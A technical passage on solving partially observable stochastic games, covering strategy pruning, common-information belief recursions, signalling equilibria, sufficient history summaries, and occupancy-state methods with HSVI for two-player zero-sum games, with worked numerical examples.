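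Pruning can also delete equilibria. Suppose player 1 can stay out or go in. Staying out gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0. If player 1 goes in, player 2 presses one of two buttons and gets 2 either way, while player 1 gets 3 from the green button and 0 from the red one. Each button very weakly dominates the other, so the algorithm deletes whichever it tests first. If it deletes red, player 1 goes in and the payoffs are 3 and 2. If it deletes green, player 1 stays out and the payoffs are 1 and 0. Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game, but which one survives depends on the order of the tests.

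Making the test's inequality strict would not fully solve the problem. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a strategy may be undominated in the whole game and still contain a strictly dominated subtree that play never reaches. Deleting the subtree would remove equilibria that rest on non-credible threats, which some analysts would welcome, but the procedure would no longer match elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

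But every equilibrium of the pruned game is also an equilibrium of the original. A player can't gain by switching to a deleted plan, because some mixture of the remaining plans does at least as well, and no such mixture improves on the player's equilibrium strategy. Pruning a zero-sum game therefore leaves its value unchanged.

### Tighter tests and larger games

The pruning test covers every belief, including beliefs that can never arise. In Farina's card game, guessing that the top card is the ace of spades is a poor choice for anyone who knows the deck is shuffled. The algorithm still keeps this guess when it reaches that stage, because it would be the best choice for a player certain that the ace was on top.

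Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, defines dominance for a single action at a single information set, and compares payoffs only for strategies that lead there. The probabilities of chance moves then matter, and guessing "ace" is strictly dominated. Removing an action always shrinks the tree, but removing a complete strategy may not, because other strategies may still use each of its actions. Ganzfried gives a polynomial-time test for two-player games that applies when the player has no decisions after that information set. In a POSG where everyone has a choice at every stage, the test initially covers only the last stage. Applying it repeatedly substantially reduced the number of decisions in a two-player all-in-or-fold poker game.

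Kumar and Zilberstein accept a small error to reach much longer horizons. Their method also deletes trees that beat the remaining ones by no more than $\varepsilon$ at any belief. They allowed each player 30 trees and raised $\varepsilon$ until the sets fit. On the broadcast channel, the method matched the exact values up to horizon 4 and ran to horizon 100, where their better version earned 82.10, compared with 48.39 for random play. The errors add up over the stages, and the reward per stage fell from 0.93 at horizon 10 to 0.82 at horizon 100. The players share a reward in both test problems, the broadcast channel and the two-player tiger problem, so we learn little about how the method performs when interests conflict. Escudie and colleagues also prune in their solver for zero-sum POSGs, and each deletion adds an error to the value function.

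The problem also grows with the number of players, and *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) reduces this growth for teams with interchangeable members. If it matters only how many players do something, and not which ones, the dynamic program can record how many follow each policy tree. Twelve players with 8 two-stage trees each have about 69 billion joint plans but only 50,388 different counts. This algorithm is equivalent to the original dynamic program, and its running time is polynomial in the number of players if the horizon, the number of groups and each player's actions and observations are fixed. Karabulut and Braun published similar methods for POSGs in 2024 and 2025. Counting players does not reduce growth with the horizon, and adding a third stage still raises the number of trees per player from 8 to 128 unless pruning removes some.

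## Recursion on what all players know

Bernstein and colleagues pass sets of plans from stage to stage because the players have no belief in common. But in many games the players share some information. In poker, for example, all players see the bets and the cards on the table, and only the hands are private. Nayyar and colleagues build a backward recursion on this shared information. It solves one small game at a time and returns strategies as well as values, whether or not the players' interests conflict. However, it requires that the players' past strategies do not affect what the shared information implies.

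### Virtual players

Player $i$'s private history consists of the common information $c$, which all players know, and the rest, $\ell_i$. The common information never shrinks. After each stage it gains some new information $z$, which may include things that only one player knew before. The private part $\ell_i$ changes only with player $i$'s own action and observation.

Nayyar and colleagues replace each player with a virtual player who sees only $c$ and chooses a decision rule $\gamma_i$, which gives the real player's action probabilities for every possible $\ell_i$. Similarly, a poker coach who sees the table but not the player's hand could write down what to do with each possible hand.

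The virtual player's strategy turns $c$ into a rule, and the rule turns $\ell_i$ into an action. The real player's strategy turns the pair $(c, \ell_i)$ into an action. These are two ways of writing the same function, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. The virtual players do not see each other's rules, so the change gives nobody extra information. Unlike the real players, however, the virtual players always know exactly the same things.

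### The belief and its update

Let $B(s, \ell_1, \ell_2)$ be the probability of state $s$ and private information $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, given only $c$. This is the common-information belief. If the players use the rules $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ and the information $z$ then becomes common, Bayes' rule gives

$$B'(s', \ell'_1, \ell'_2) \propto \sum B(s, \ell_1, \ell_2)\, \gamma_1(a_1 \mid \ell_1)\, \gamma_2(a_2 \mid \ell_2)\, P(s', o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

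The sum runs over all old states, private information, actions and observations that lead to $\ell'_1$, $\ell'_2$ and $z$. In a POMDP, the player's whole history counts as common information, so a rule is a known action and the formula reduces to the usual belief update. With two players, the formula generally still depends on the rules. For example, if player 1's action is public, player 2 can infer something about $\ell_1$ from it only by knowing how $\gamma_1$ depends on $\ell_1$.

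The key assumption of Nayyar and colleagues, strategy independence of beliefs, is that any two strategy profiles that give $c$ positive probability also give the same belief $B$. The update then simplifies to $B' = F(B, z)$, which contains no decision rules, so each virtual player can compute it without knowing how the other plays. Alice and Bob's game violates the assumption because Bob's belief after Alice's pick depends on her probabilities $p$ and $q$.

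### Games that satisfy the condition

In the simplest case, the players share everything, and their common belief is the belief state of a single player who has all the observations. Under one-step delayed sharing, each player learns the others' observations and actions one stage late, so only the latest observation is private. By the time the others see a player's action, they also see the observation behind it, so they don't have to infer it from the action. To find the common belief, we update the pooled belief about the last state using the known actions, then extend it to include the probabilities of the new private observations.

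A two-stage delay in sharing information is already too long for this recursion, because the current state then depends on actions from the previous stage that the players have not yet shared. Predicting those actions from the common information requires knowing the players' decision rules.

Strategy independence also holds if nobody's actions affect the state and the players share their observations after some fixed delay, however long. The actions still affect the payoffs, but they must stay out of the common information, because a public action could reveal an observation before its time. Two other cases combine these ideas:

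- One player controls the state and has no private information, while the other player's observations become public after any fixed delay. The controlling player has nothing to reveal.
- Everyone sees a public state and all past actions, and chance draws each player a fresh private state at every stage that depends only on the public state and the actions. An action may reveal the old private state, but it no longer matters.

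### One Bayesian game for each belief

Under strategy independence, the recursion starts with the last stage. For each belief $B$, we set up a one-stage Bayesian game, a simultaneous game in which each player has private information. Chance draws $(s, \ell_1, \ell_2)$ from $B$, player $i$ sees $\ell_i$ and chooses an action, and player $i$ earns $R_i(s, a)$. We find an equilibrium of this game and record its rules and each player's expected payoff $V^1_i(B)$.

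With $t + 1$ stages to go, the stage game for belief $B$ is the same except that player $i$'s payoff is

$$R_i(s, a) + V^t_i\big(F(B, z)\big).$$

An equilibrium of this game gives the rules for that stage and the values $V^{t+1}_i(B)$. Every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, so every step of the recursion has a solution. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the resulting rules form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, even against deviations that use the whole history. Every finite game that satisfies their conditions therefore has an equilibrium in which each player chooses actions using only $B$ and $\ell_i$. In a zero-sum game, the payoff of this equilibrium is the value of the game.

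In each stage game, a player can choose the best action for each $\ell_i$ separately because $F$ does not contain the decision rules. If it did, the action a player planned for one hand would change what the others inferred when the player held a different hand. Bob's two replies were linked in a similar way through Alice's choice.

### A two-stage example

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two players who want to keep their costs low. The state is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 at the start. Player 1 sees it exactly, and player 2 sees it correctly with probability 2/3. After each stage, they share what they saw and did. Each player chooses 0 or 1:

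| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Costs in state 0 | Costs in state 1 | Chance of state 1 next, from state 0 | Chance of state 1 next, from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

In the second stage, both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium for every belief. Player 2's cost is 0, the least possible. Player 1's cost is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and choosing 0 instead would not change it. Player 1's expected cost is therefore the probability of state 1. At the start of the second stage, this probability can only be 3/4, 1/2 or 3/5, depending on the first state and on whether the players chose the same action.

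In the first stage, each player chooses the opposite of what they see. Suppose the state is 1. Player 2 then chooses 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If player 1 chooses 0, the expected cost over both stages is

$$\tfrac23 \big(0 + \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac13 \big(1 + \tfrac35\big) = \tfrac{13}{15},$$

while choosing 1 costs $\frac23 \cdot \frac35 + \frac13 \cdot \frac32 = \frac{9}{10}$. Both actions have the same expected cost of 1/3 in the first stage, and only the second stage makes 0 better. In state 0, choosing 1 costs player 1 0.7 and choosing 0 costs about 0.98. Player 1's expected cost is the average of 13/15 and 0.7, which is 47/60.

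Player 2 incurs no cost in the second stage, so it only has to minimize its first-stage cost. Choosing the opposite of the signal costs 1 when the signal is wrong, which has probability 1/3. Choosing the same as the signal costs 1 when the signal is right, which has probability 2/3. Player 2 therefore chooses the opposite of the signal, and the equilibrium costs are 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2.

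Player 1's first action reveals the state completely, but this does no harm, because player 2 is about to learn the state anyway.

The result depends on which equilibrium we choose in each stage game. For example, when the second stage starts from the belief 1/2, the first-stage rules are also an equilibrium of that stage. Player 1's cost in that stage would then be 1/6 instead of 1/2, and player 2's would be 1/3 instead of 0. Either choice leads to an equilibrium of the whole game, but the two choices pass different values back to the first stage.

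### The true belief and the belief the others hold

Without strategy independence, the virtual players still exist and their equilibria still match those of the real game, but a step in the proof fails. Under strategy independence, if player 1's rule depends only on $B$, player 2 also has a best response that depends only on $B$, so we can restrict the search to strategies of this kind.

Suppose now that the update contains the rules. The players expect each other to use $\psi_1(B)$ and $\psi_2(B)$, so player 1 updates the belief to

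$$B' = F\big(B, \psi_1(B), \psi_2(B), z\big).$$

If player 2 secretly uses a different rule, player 1 keeps using $B'$, just as Bob kept his belief of 1/3 when Alice secretly switched. The true belief $B^*$ follows from the rule player 2 actually used. Player 2 needs $B^*$ to predict payoffs and $B'$ to predict player 1. As Nayyar and colleagues show, player 2's best response is therefore a function of the pair $(B^*, B')$ and may not be a function of either one alone.

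If the virtual players could see each other's past rules, both would have the true belief, but that would be the announced game again. This approach works for teams, but in other games it can add equilibria that the original game does not have, such as the one in which Bob always chooses up.

### Private states that the others can only guess

In some games, a deviating player does not need the true belief. In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, each player $i$ has a private state $x_i$ and sees it exactly. All actions are public, and given the actions, the private states change independently of one another. The common-information belief is then a product of beliefs $B_1, \dots, B_n$ about the players' states. If player 2 deviates, the others form a wrong belief about $x_2$, but player 2 knows $x_2$. Player 2's beliefs about the others are still correct, because they depend only on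 what the others did. Player 2 therefore has a best response that depends only on $x_2$ and the belief that the others hold.

Actions still carry information here, which economists call signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, for example, workers choose a level of education partly to show employers that they are able. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, give a recursion for this setting. After the joint action $a$, they update the belief about player $i$ in two steps:

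$$\hat B_i(x_i) = \frac{\gamma_i(a_i \mid x_i)\, B_i(x_i)}{\sum_{y} \gamma_i(a_i \mid y)\, B_i(y)}, \qquad B'_i(x'_i) = \sum_{x_i} Q_i(x'_i \mid x_i, a)\, \hat B_i(x_i).$$

The first step infers the current private state from the action, and the second applies $Q_i$, which gives the probabilities of the next private state. If the denominator is zero, player $i$ has taken an action the rule excludes, and the update skips the first step, as if the action carried no information. Other ways of handling this case may lead to different equilibria.

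Going backwards, they look for rules $\gamma^*$ for every belief $B$ such that, for every player $i$ and private state $x_i$,

$$\gamma^*_i(\cdot \mid x_i) \in \arg\max_{\gamma_i(\cdot \mid x_i)} \mathbb{E}\Big[R_i(x, a) + V^t_i\big(F(B, \gamma^*, a), x'_i\big) \,\Big|\, x_i\Big],$$

where player $i$ uses $\gamma_i$ and the others use $\gamma^*_{-i}$. The belief update $F$ contains $\gamma^*$, even for player $i$. If it contained $\gamma_i$, the others would be adjusting their beliefs to a deviation they cannot see. The unknown $\gamma^*$ therefore appears on both sides, and each stage requires solving a fixed-point problem. In the stage games of Nayyar and colleagues, each new piece of common information leads to a belief, and so to a continuation value, that we can compute before solving the game. Here, the belief and the continuation value that follow each action depend on the solution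 itself.

A forward pass then starts from the known initial belief, reads off the rules, and updates the belief after each action. This gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which no player can gain even by using the whole history. Vasal and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every equilibrium whose strategies depend only on the common belief and the player's own current state solves these equations.

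### Signalling a high cost

Vasal and colleagues apply the method to two players who decide in each of two rounds whether to contribute to a public good. Each player earns 1 in a round if at least one of them contributes. A player's cost of contributing is 1.2 with probability 0.1 and 0.2 otherwise. This cost is the same in both rounds, and only that player knows it. Each player sees the other's first decision before the second round.

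In the second round, a high-cost player never contributes. A low-cost player gets 0.8 by contributing, and otherwise gets 1 if the other contributes. Let $B_i$ be the probability that player $i$ has a high cost. One solution for every pair of beliefs is:

- If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both below 0.2, each low-cost player mixes so that the total probability of a contribution by that player is 0.8. Both are then indifferent.
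- If only one of them is below 0.2, that player contributes if their cost is low, and the other does not contribute.
- If both are above 0.2, every low-cost player contributes.

With these second-round rules, the first round has a solution in which player 1 never contributes and player 2 contributes exactly when their cost is low. If low-cost player 2 contributes, player 1 learns that the cost is low, and player 2 gets 0.8 in each round. If low-cost player 2 holds back, player 1 concludes that the cost is high and contributes in the second round with probability 0.9, so player 2 gets only 0 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. Low-cost player 1 expects 0.9 + 0.8 from holding back and 0.8 + 0.8 from contributing, so neither low-cost player wants to switch.

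There is also a symmetric solution, in which each low-cost player contributes in the first round with probability 20/27. Contributing gives a player a certain 0.8 in that round, while holding back gives 1 only if the other contributes, which has probability 2/3. But a player who holds back also raises the other's belief that its cost is high from 0.1 to 0.3, which makes the other more likely to contribute in the second round. These effects balance, so a low-cost player expects 1.6 either way.

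In this game the rule for one round consists of four probabilities, one for each player and cost. Each is 0, 1 or strictly between them, so there are $3^4 = 81$ cases to check. In 16 of them every probability is 0 or 1, and checking such a case takes only a few inequalities.

### When no fixed point exists

The recursion of Nayyar and colleagues always finds an equilibrium at each stage, but the fixed-point problem may have no solution. Nash's existence proof relies on payoffs that change continuously with the players' strategies, but in the fixed-point problem the next stage's values can jump.

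A version of the broadcast channel in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* gives an example. Both players earn 1 when exactly one of them sends a message. A player whose buffer is full at the end of a stage loses 1 on average, because a new message may arrive and get lost. With one stage to go, suppose the common belief gives a probability of 0.6 that player 2's buffer is full. If the probability that player 1's buffer is full is slightly below 2/3, both players send whenever they can, and player 1 with a full buffer expects $1 - 2 \times 0.6 = -0.2$. If it is 2/3 or slightly above, player 2 does not send, and player 1 with a full buffer gets 1. A small change in the first-stage rules can move the belief across 2/3, which makes player 1's value with a full buffer jump by 1.2.

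The paper still found a solution numerically for the two-stage version of this game. Its existence proof covers games in which nobody's actions affect the private states and no player's payoff depends on their own private state. The players can then ignore their private information, so their actions reveal nothing. Tang and colleagues used the three-stage version of Alice and Bob's game to refute the general conjecture that a solution always exists. The conjecture had been plausible because the belief and the private state contain everything that affects future payoffs.

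Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, reports that existence is settled for zero-sum games because their value functions are continuous. Alice and Bob's zero-sum game is a counterexample. The last-stage value $W(b)$ is continuous, but it is an average over what Alice knows. When she knows that $X_2 = +1$, her value drops from 2 to 0 as Bob's belief rises past 1/3 and he switches from up to down. The fixed-point condition uses this conditional value, because Alice picks separately for each $X_1$.

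The same paper extends the recursion to private states that are correlated between players but never change. Each player's belief about the others is then the common belief conditioned on the player's own state. For correlated states that do change, Vasal expects no such recursion to exist, because the players would need beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on without end. Whether some special structure avoids this was left open.

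### What a player can safely forget

Tang and colleagues (2024) instead look for summaries of the private history that do not depend on anyone's strategy. A summary $k_i$ is a fixed function of $h_i$ that player $i$ can update from its previous value and the latest information. The paper defines two conditions on such summaries.

The summaries are mutually sufficient if, whenever the other players use only their own summaries, $k_i$ predicts player $i$'s next summary and expected reward as well as the full history does. This holds if $k_i$ and $h_i$ always give the same belief about the state and the other players' summaries. Tang and colleagues prove that there is then at least one Nash equilibrium, and at least one sequential equilibrium, in which all players use only their summaries. These remain equilibria even when players may deviate to strategies that use the full history.

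The proof treats each player's best response as a one-player dynamic program on the summaries. It cannot use Kuhn's theorem, because a player who remembers only $k_i$ may have forgotten earlier actions.

In a game where everyone sees the state, the current state is a mutually sufficient summary. Under strategy independence, the pair of the common-information belief and $\ell_i$ is also a mutually sufficient summary, which gives another proof that the equilibria of Nayyar and colleagues exist.

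A summary $k_i$ is unilaterally sufficient if it works for player $i$ whatever the others remember. Formally, the distribution of the state and all histories must split into two factors,

$$\Pr(s, h_i, h_{-i} \mid k_i) = G_i(h_i \mid k_i)\, H_i(s, h_{-i} \mid k_i),$$

where $G_i$ depends only on player $i$'s strategy and $H_i$ only on the others' strategies. Once player $i$ knows $k_i$, the forgotten details reveal nothing about the state, the others' histories or the way the others play.

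If every player has a unilaterally sufficient summary, the players can reach every Nash equilibrium payoff and every sequential equilibrium payoff of the game with strategies that use only the summaries. A strategy that does use the forgotten details uses them merely as a private coin toss. Player $i$ can replace it with

$$\rho_i(a_i \mid k_i) = \sum_{h_i} G_i(h_i \mid k_i)\, \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

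which randomises directly with the same average probabilities. Making this replacement for one player after another leaves all the payoffs unchanged and preserves the equilibrium.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for mutually sufficient summaries, as a small game shows. Alice picks 0 or 1, and she gains that amount while Bob loses it. Bob sees her pick and then chooses $-1$ or $+1$, which is added to Alice's payoff and does not affect his own. Summaries in which Alice remembers everything and Bob remembers nothing are mutually sufficient. With these summaries, Bob cannot react to Alice's pick, so she always picks 1 and he gets $-1$. But if Bob remembers her pick, there is also an equilibrium in which he chooses $+1$ after 0 and $-1$ after 1. Alice then picks 0, because that gives her a total of 1 while picking 1 would give her 0, and Bob gets 0. This equilibrium is impossible if Bob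 forgets her pick, even though the pick no longer affects anyone's future payoff.

When the private states evolve independently and the actions are public, the public history and a player's current private state form a unilaterally sufficient summary, so the player can forget their own past private states. The difficulty comes from also replacing the public history with a belief. Tang and colleagues found the same contrast in their 2021 paper on games among teams, where equilibria always exist if the players compress only their private information, but may not if they also compress the common information.

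| What players act on | Does an equilibrium always exist? | Are all Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilaterally sufficient summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Mutually sufficient summaries | Yes | Not always |
| Common-information belief and private information, with strategy-independent beliefs | Yes | Not always |
| Common-information belief and private information, with strategy-dependent beliefs | Not always | Not always |

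Even a unilaterally sufficient summary can lose equilibrium payoffs under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the game where Bob knows his type and Alice has an irrelevant coin, such a summary leaves out Alice's coin. Without it, she can no longer justify the off-path behaviour that keeps Bob from choosing $-1$, and the equilibrium in which she gets 1 disappears. A stricter version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed in 1996, coincides with sequential equilibrium when there are two players, so the summary loses no equilibrium payoffs in that case. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the same holds with more players.

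The second part of the open problem about strategy-dependent summaries is whether any of them can preserve all the equilibria of the game. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* doesn't settle either part, since it covers only one class of games. It also describes work by Kartik and Nayyar, who use dynamic programming on games with signalling to compute upper and lower values rather than equilibrium strategies.

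## A planner's recursion for two-player zero-sum games

Nayyar and colleagues' recursion fails when beliefs depend on strategies, because a player who secretly deviates needs one belief to predict payoffs and another to predict the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an offline planner can avoid this problem when computing the value. The planner chooses both players' decision rules before play begins, so it knows them all. Bellman's principle then holds for every finite-horizon zero-sum POSG, whatever each player observes. However, the recursion runs on a state that neither player can see and that may have as many entries as there are pairs of histories.

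The idea comes from research on teams. Buffet and colleagues trace it to Szer and colleagues, whose planner built a team's joint plan one stage at a time and kept a list of all the rules chosen so far. Dibangoye and colleagues later showed that a single probability distribution can replace the list.

### The occupancy state

This distribution is the occupancy state $\sigma$. It gives the probability $\sigma(s, h_1, h_2)$ that the state is $s$ and the players have histories $h_1$ and $h_2$, given the decision rules the planner has chosen so far. Before the first stage it is $b_0$, with empty histories. If the players then use the rules $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the next occupancy state $\sigma' = \tau(\sigma, \gamma_1, \gamma_2)$ is

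$$\sigma'(s', h_1a_1o_1, h_2a_2o_2) = \gamma_1(a_1 \mid h_1)\, \gamma_2(a_2 \mid h_2) \sum_s \sigma(s, h_1, h_2)\, P(s', o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

The expected reward of the stage for player 1 is

$$r(\sigma, \gamma_1, \gamma_2) = \sum_{s, h_1, h_2} \sigma(s, h_1, h_2) \sum_{a_1, a_2} \gamma_1(a_1 \mid h_1)\, \gamma_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\, R_1(s, a_1, a_2).$$

The update resembles the one for the common-information belief, but it has no division because the planner observes nothing to condition on. A given pair of rules always leads to the same next occupancy state. For teams, Garrido-Merchán points out that the occupancy state has absorbed all the randomness of the game, leaving a search over sequences of decision rules.

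In Alice and Bob's game, the occupancy state after Alice's move has four positive entries. The entry for $X_1 = +1$ and Alice picking $+1$ is $p/2$, and the other three are $(1-p)/2$, $q/2$ and $(1-q)/2$.

The planner can also leave out the hidden state and store only the probabilities of pairs of histories. Given both histories, the players' action probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, so the distribution over states depends only on the rules of the game.

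### Each step is a game over decision rules

Let $V_t(\sigma)$ be the value of the game when it starts at $\sigma$ with $t$ stages to go, and set $V_0 = 0$. The recursion is

$$V_{t+1}(\sigma) = \max_{\gamma_1} \min_{\gamma_2} \big\{ r(\sigma, \gamma_1, \gamma_2) + V_t\big(\tau(\sigma, \gamma_1, \gamma_2)\big) \big\}.$$

For Alice and Bob, the last stage is worth $\min(p, \frac{q}{2}) + \min(1-q, \frac{1-p}{2})$. Adding Alice's expected bonus gives $F(p, q)$, whose maximum is 3/4.

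A single step of this recursion is harder to solve than an ordinary matrix game. If Alice always picks the same number as $X_1$, or always picks the opposite, Bob can work out $X_2$ and $F$ is 1/12. A payoff table for these two rules would give 1/12 for any mixture of them, but picking at random for both values of $X_1$ gives 7/12, because Bob then learns nothing from her pick. Buffet and colleagues call this an "abnormal-form game" and prove that its maximin and minimax values are still equal.

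### Why the planner may know both players' rules

In the recursion, $V_t$ is the value of a game that starts at a known $\sigma'$. To know $\sigma'$, player 1 would have to know player 2's rule, which is hidden in the real game. The argument that this does no harm begins by fixing player 1's rule $\gamma_1$ for the current stage. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the players' strategies for the later stages, and let $C(\sigma', \pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected reward from those stages. Then

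$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\gamma_2, \pi_2} \{r + C\} = \min_{\gamma_2, \pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} \{r + C\} = \min_{\gamma_2} \Big\{ r + \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} C \Big\} = \min_{\gamma_2} \big\{ r + V_t(\sigma') \big\}.$$

On the left, player 1 commits to $\pi_1$ without knowing $\gamma_2$, whereas after the first equals sign, player 1 chooses $\pi_1$ knowing $\gamma_2$. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem, so knowing the opponent's rule does not increase the payoff player 1 can guarantee. Maximising over $\gamma_1$ then gives the recursion.

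The theorem requires a payoff that is linear in each player's choice, but the payoff contains products of one player's action probabilities at different stages. In *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) therefore use mixed strategies over the whole game, restricted to those that lead to the given $\sigma$, and extend Kuhn's theorem to this restricted set.

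The last equality also requires $\sigma'$ to have a single value. In a zero-sum game all equilibria from $\sigma'$ have the same value, so the planner need not know which of them the players would follow. With other payoffs there may be several values, and $V_t(\sigma')$ is undefined until someone chooses among them. A team's planner can choose the best one.

Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, had earlier reduced the zero-sum POSG to a game with shared observations by assuming that rational players can see each other's decision rules. Delage and colleagues object that this assumption needs a proof, because opponents want to deceive each other rather than coordinate as teammates do. Their own proof, which keeps the rules hidden, justifies the reduction for the value but not for the strategies.

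### Concave in one marginal, convex in the other

Occupancy states form a continuum, so $V_t$ cannot be stored in a table. Smallwood and Sondik overcame the same difficulty for POMDPs by proving that the value function is piecewise linear and convex. Much of the research on zero-sum POSGs has been a search for a comparable property.

Wiggers and colleagues split the occupancy state into two factors,

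$$\sigma(h_1, h_2) = m_1(h_1)\, c_1(h_2 \mid h_1),$$

where the marginal $m_1$ gives the probabilities of player 1's histories and the conditional part $c_1$ gives player 1's beliefs about player 2's history. Suppose we fix $c_1$ and player 2's later strategy $\pi_2$. Player 1 then faces a best-response POMDP with a separate solution for each history $h_1$, worth $\nu(h_1)$. The total is $\sum m_1(h_1)\, \nu(h_1)$, which is linear in $m_1$. Player 2 chooses the $\pi_2$ that makes this total smallest, so the value is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave in $m_1$. Exchanging the players shows that it is convex in $m_2$ when $c_2$ is fixed.

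To see why the direction is this one, suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two marginals $m_1$ applies. Player 1 loses nothing by not seeing the coin, because player 1 knows $h_1$ and the beliefs given each $h_1$ are the same under both marginals. Player 2 may lose something, because player 2 must use the same strategy in both cases. The value to player 1 at the average of the two marginals is therefore at least the average of the values at each. If the conditional part differed too, player 1 might also want to see the coin, and the argument would fail.

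The value of Bob's last stage, $W(b) = \min(2b, 1-b)$, has this shape. Alice's history determines Bob's, so the conditional part never changes. The value of the last stage is therefore concave in the whole occupancy state.

The result lets a program reuse a solution, because any strategy of player 2 gives a linear function that bounds the value from above for every marginal with the same conditional part. But a change in the opponent's earlier rules usually changes the conditional part, and the bound then no longer applies. Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) therefore say in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* that the property alone does not carry values over from one experience to another.

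### Lipschitz continuity

Buffet and colleagues avoided convexity and proved that nearby occupancy states have similar values. If both players' strategies are fixed, the payoff is an average over the entries of $\sigma$. With $n$ stages left, each term in this average is between $n$ times the smallest reward and $n$ times the largest. Two occupancy states whose entries differ by a total of $d$ disagree about where to put a probability of $d/2$, so their payoffs differ by at most $\frac{d}{2} n (r_{\max} - r_{\min})$. Maximising and minimising over strategies cannot widen this gap. Hence

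$$|V_n(\sigma) - V_n(\sigma')| \le \lambda_n \|\sigma - \sigma'\|_1, \qquad \lambda_n = \tfrac{n}{2}(r_{\max} - r_{\min}).$$

Once a program has the value at one occupancy state, it has upper and lower bounds on the value at every other. These bounds form cones with slope $\lambda_n$ and are often loose. In Bob's last stage, for example, the payoffs range from 0 to 2, so $\lambda_1 = 1$. Given $W(1/3) = 2/3$ and $W(1) = 0$, the cones show only that $W(1/2)$ is between 1/3 and 1. Concavity raises the lower bound to 1/2, which is the exact value.

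### A search that must end

Buffet and colleagues used these bounds to adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP algorithm by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons. Delage and colleagues turned the adaptation into a working program. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value and repeats four steps:

1. Begin at the first occupancy state. Choose player 1's rule as if the upper bound were the true value, and player 2's rule as if the lower bound were.
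2. Compute the next occupancy state from the two rules and choose rules again.
3. Stop when the two bounds are close enough, or at the last stage, where the program solves the remaining game exactly.
4. Go back along the path and tighten both bounds at every occupancy state on it.

The search ends when the bounds at the initial occupancy state differ by at most $\varepsilon$. In a POMDP, finitely many beliefs can follow each belief, so the search cannot keep finding new ones at a given depth. Here there are infinitely many decision rules, so every path might visit new occupancy states. Delage and colleagues therefore end a path only when the gap between the bounds is at most $\varepsilon$ minus a margin that grows with depth. By Lipschitz continuity, the gap is then also small enough throughout a ball of radius $\rho$ around each visited state. Finitely many such balls cover the space, so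 the search must end. A smaller $\rho$ gives shorter paths but requires more of them.

Directly choosing player 1's rule against the cones would be intractable. Delage and colleagues instead bound the remaining value after player 1's rule is fixed but before player 2 replies. They keep a list of player 2's strategies for the rest of the game, each with an upper bound on what player 1 can earn against it. For each strategy on the list, the bound is linear in player 1's rule, so a linear program finds the best rule.

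Suppose the list for Alice's stage contains only "always up" and "always down". Alice's payoffs against them are

$$\tfrac{p+q}{12} + 1 + p - q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{p+q}{12} + \tfrac{1 - p + q}{2}.$$

The smaller of the two is largest at $p = 2/3$, $q = 1$, which gives an upper bound of 29/36, or about 0.81. Against this rule, Bob's best reply is to play down after $+1$ and up after $-1$. Adding this reply to the list moves the program's solution to $p = 1/3$, $q = 2/3$ and lowers the upper bound to 3/4, the exact value, so three of Bob's four plans are enough.

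Buffet and colleagues suggest getting the first bounds from easier games, in which one player has more information or the opponent becomes a collaborator. If Bob worked with Alice, they would reach 25/12, which is an upper bound. If he could see $X_2$, the game would be worth 1/6, which is a lower bound. Making everyone's observations public doesn't provide such a bound, because it helps both players.

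### A maximum of concave functions

Cunha and colleagues found a stronger property by changing the coordinates. For each history $h_2$ of player 2, let $c_{h_2}(s, h_1)$ be the distribution over the state and player 1's history given $h_2$. This is the conditional state at $h_2$. If player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 can minimise separately at every history, and the result at $h_2$ is a minimum of linear functions of $c_{h_2}$. Player 1 then picks the strategy with the largest total, so

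$$V(\sigma) = \max_{\Gamma} \sum_{h_2} m_2(h_2) \min_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \alpha \cdot c_{h_2},$$

where each set $\Gamma$ of vectors $\alpha$ belongs to one strategy of player 1. Each strategy gives a concave function of $\sigma$ shaped like a tent, and the value is the upper surface of many tents.

Such a surface may be neither convex nor concave. Suppose that in the last stage the state is $+1$ with probability $b$ and neither player sees it. Player 1 either takes a safe payoff of 1/4 or plays on, which gives the payoffs of Bob's last stage. Player 2 simultaneously chooses up or down. The value is $\max(\frac14, \min(2b, 1-b))$. It is 1/4 at $b = 0$, 2/3 at $b = 1/3$ and 1/4 at $b = 1$, so it is not convex. It is also not concave, because its value at $b = 1/6$ is 1/3, which is less than 11/24, the average of its values at 0 and 1/3.

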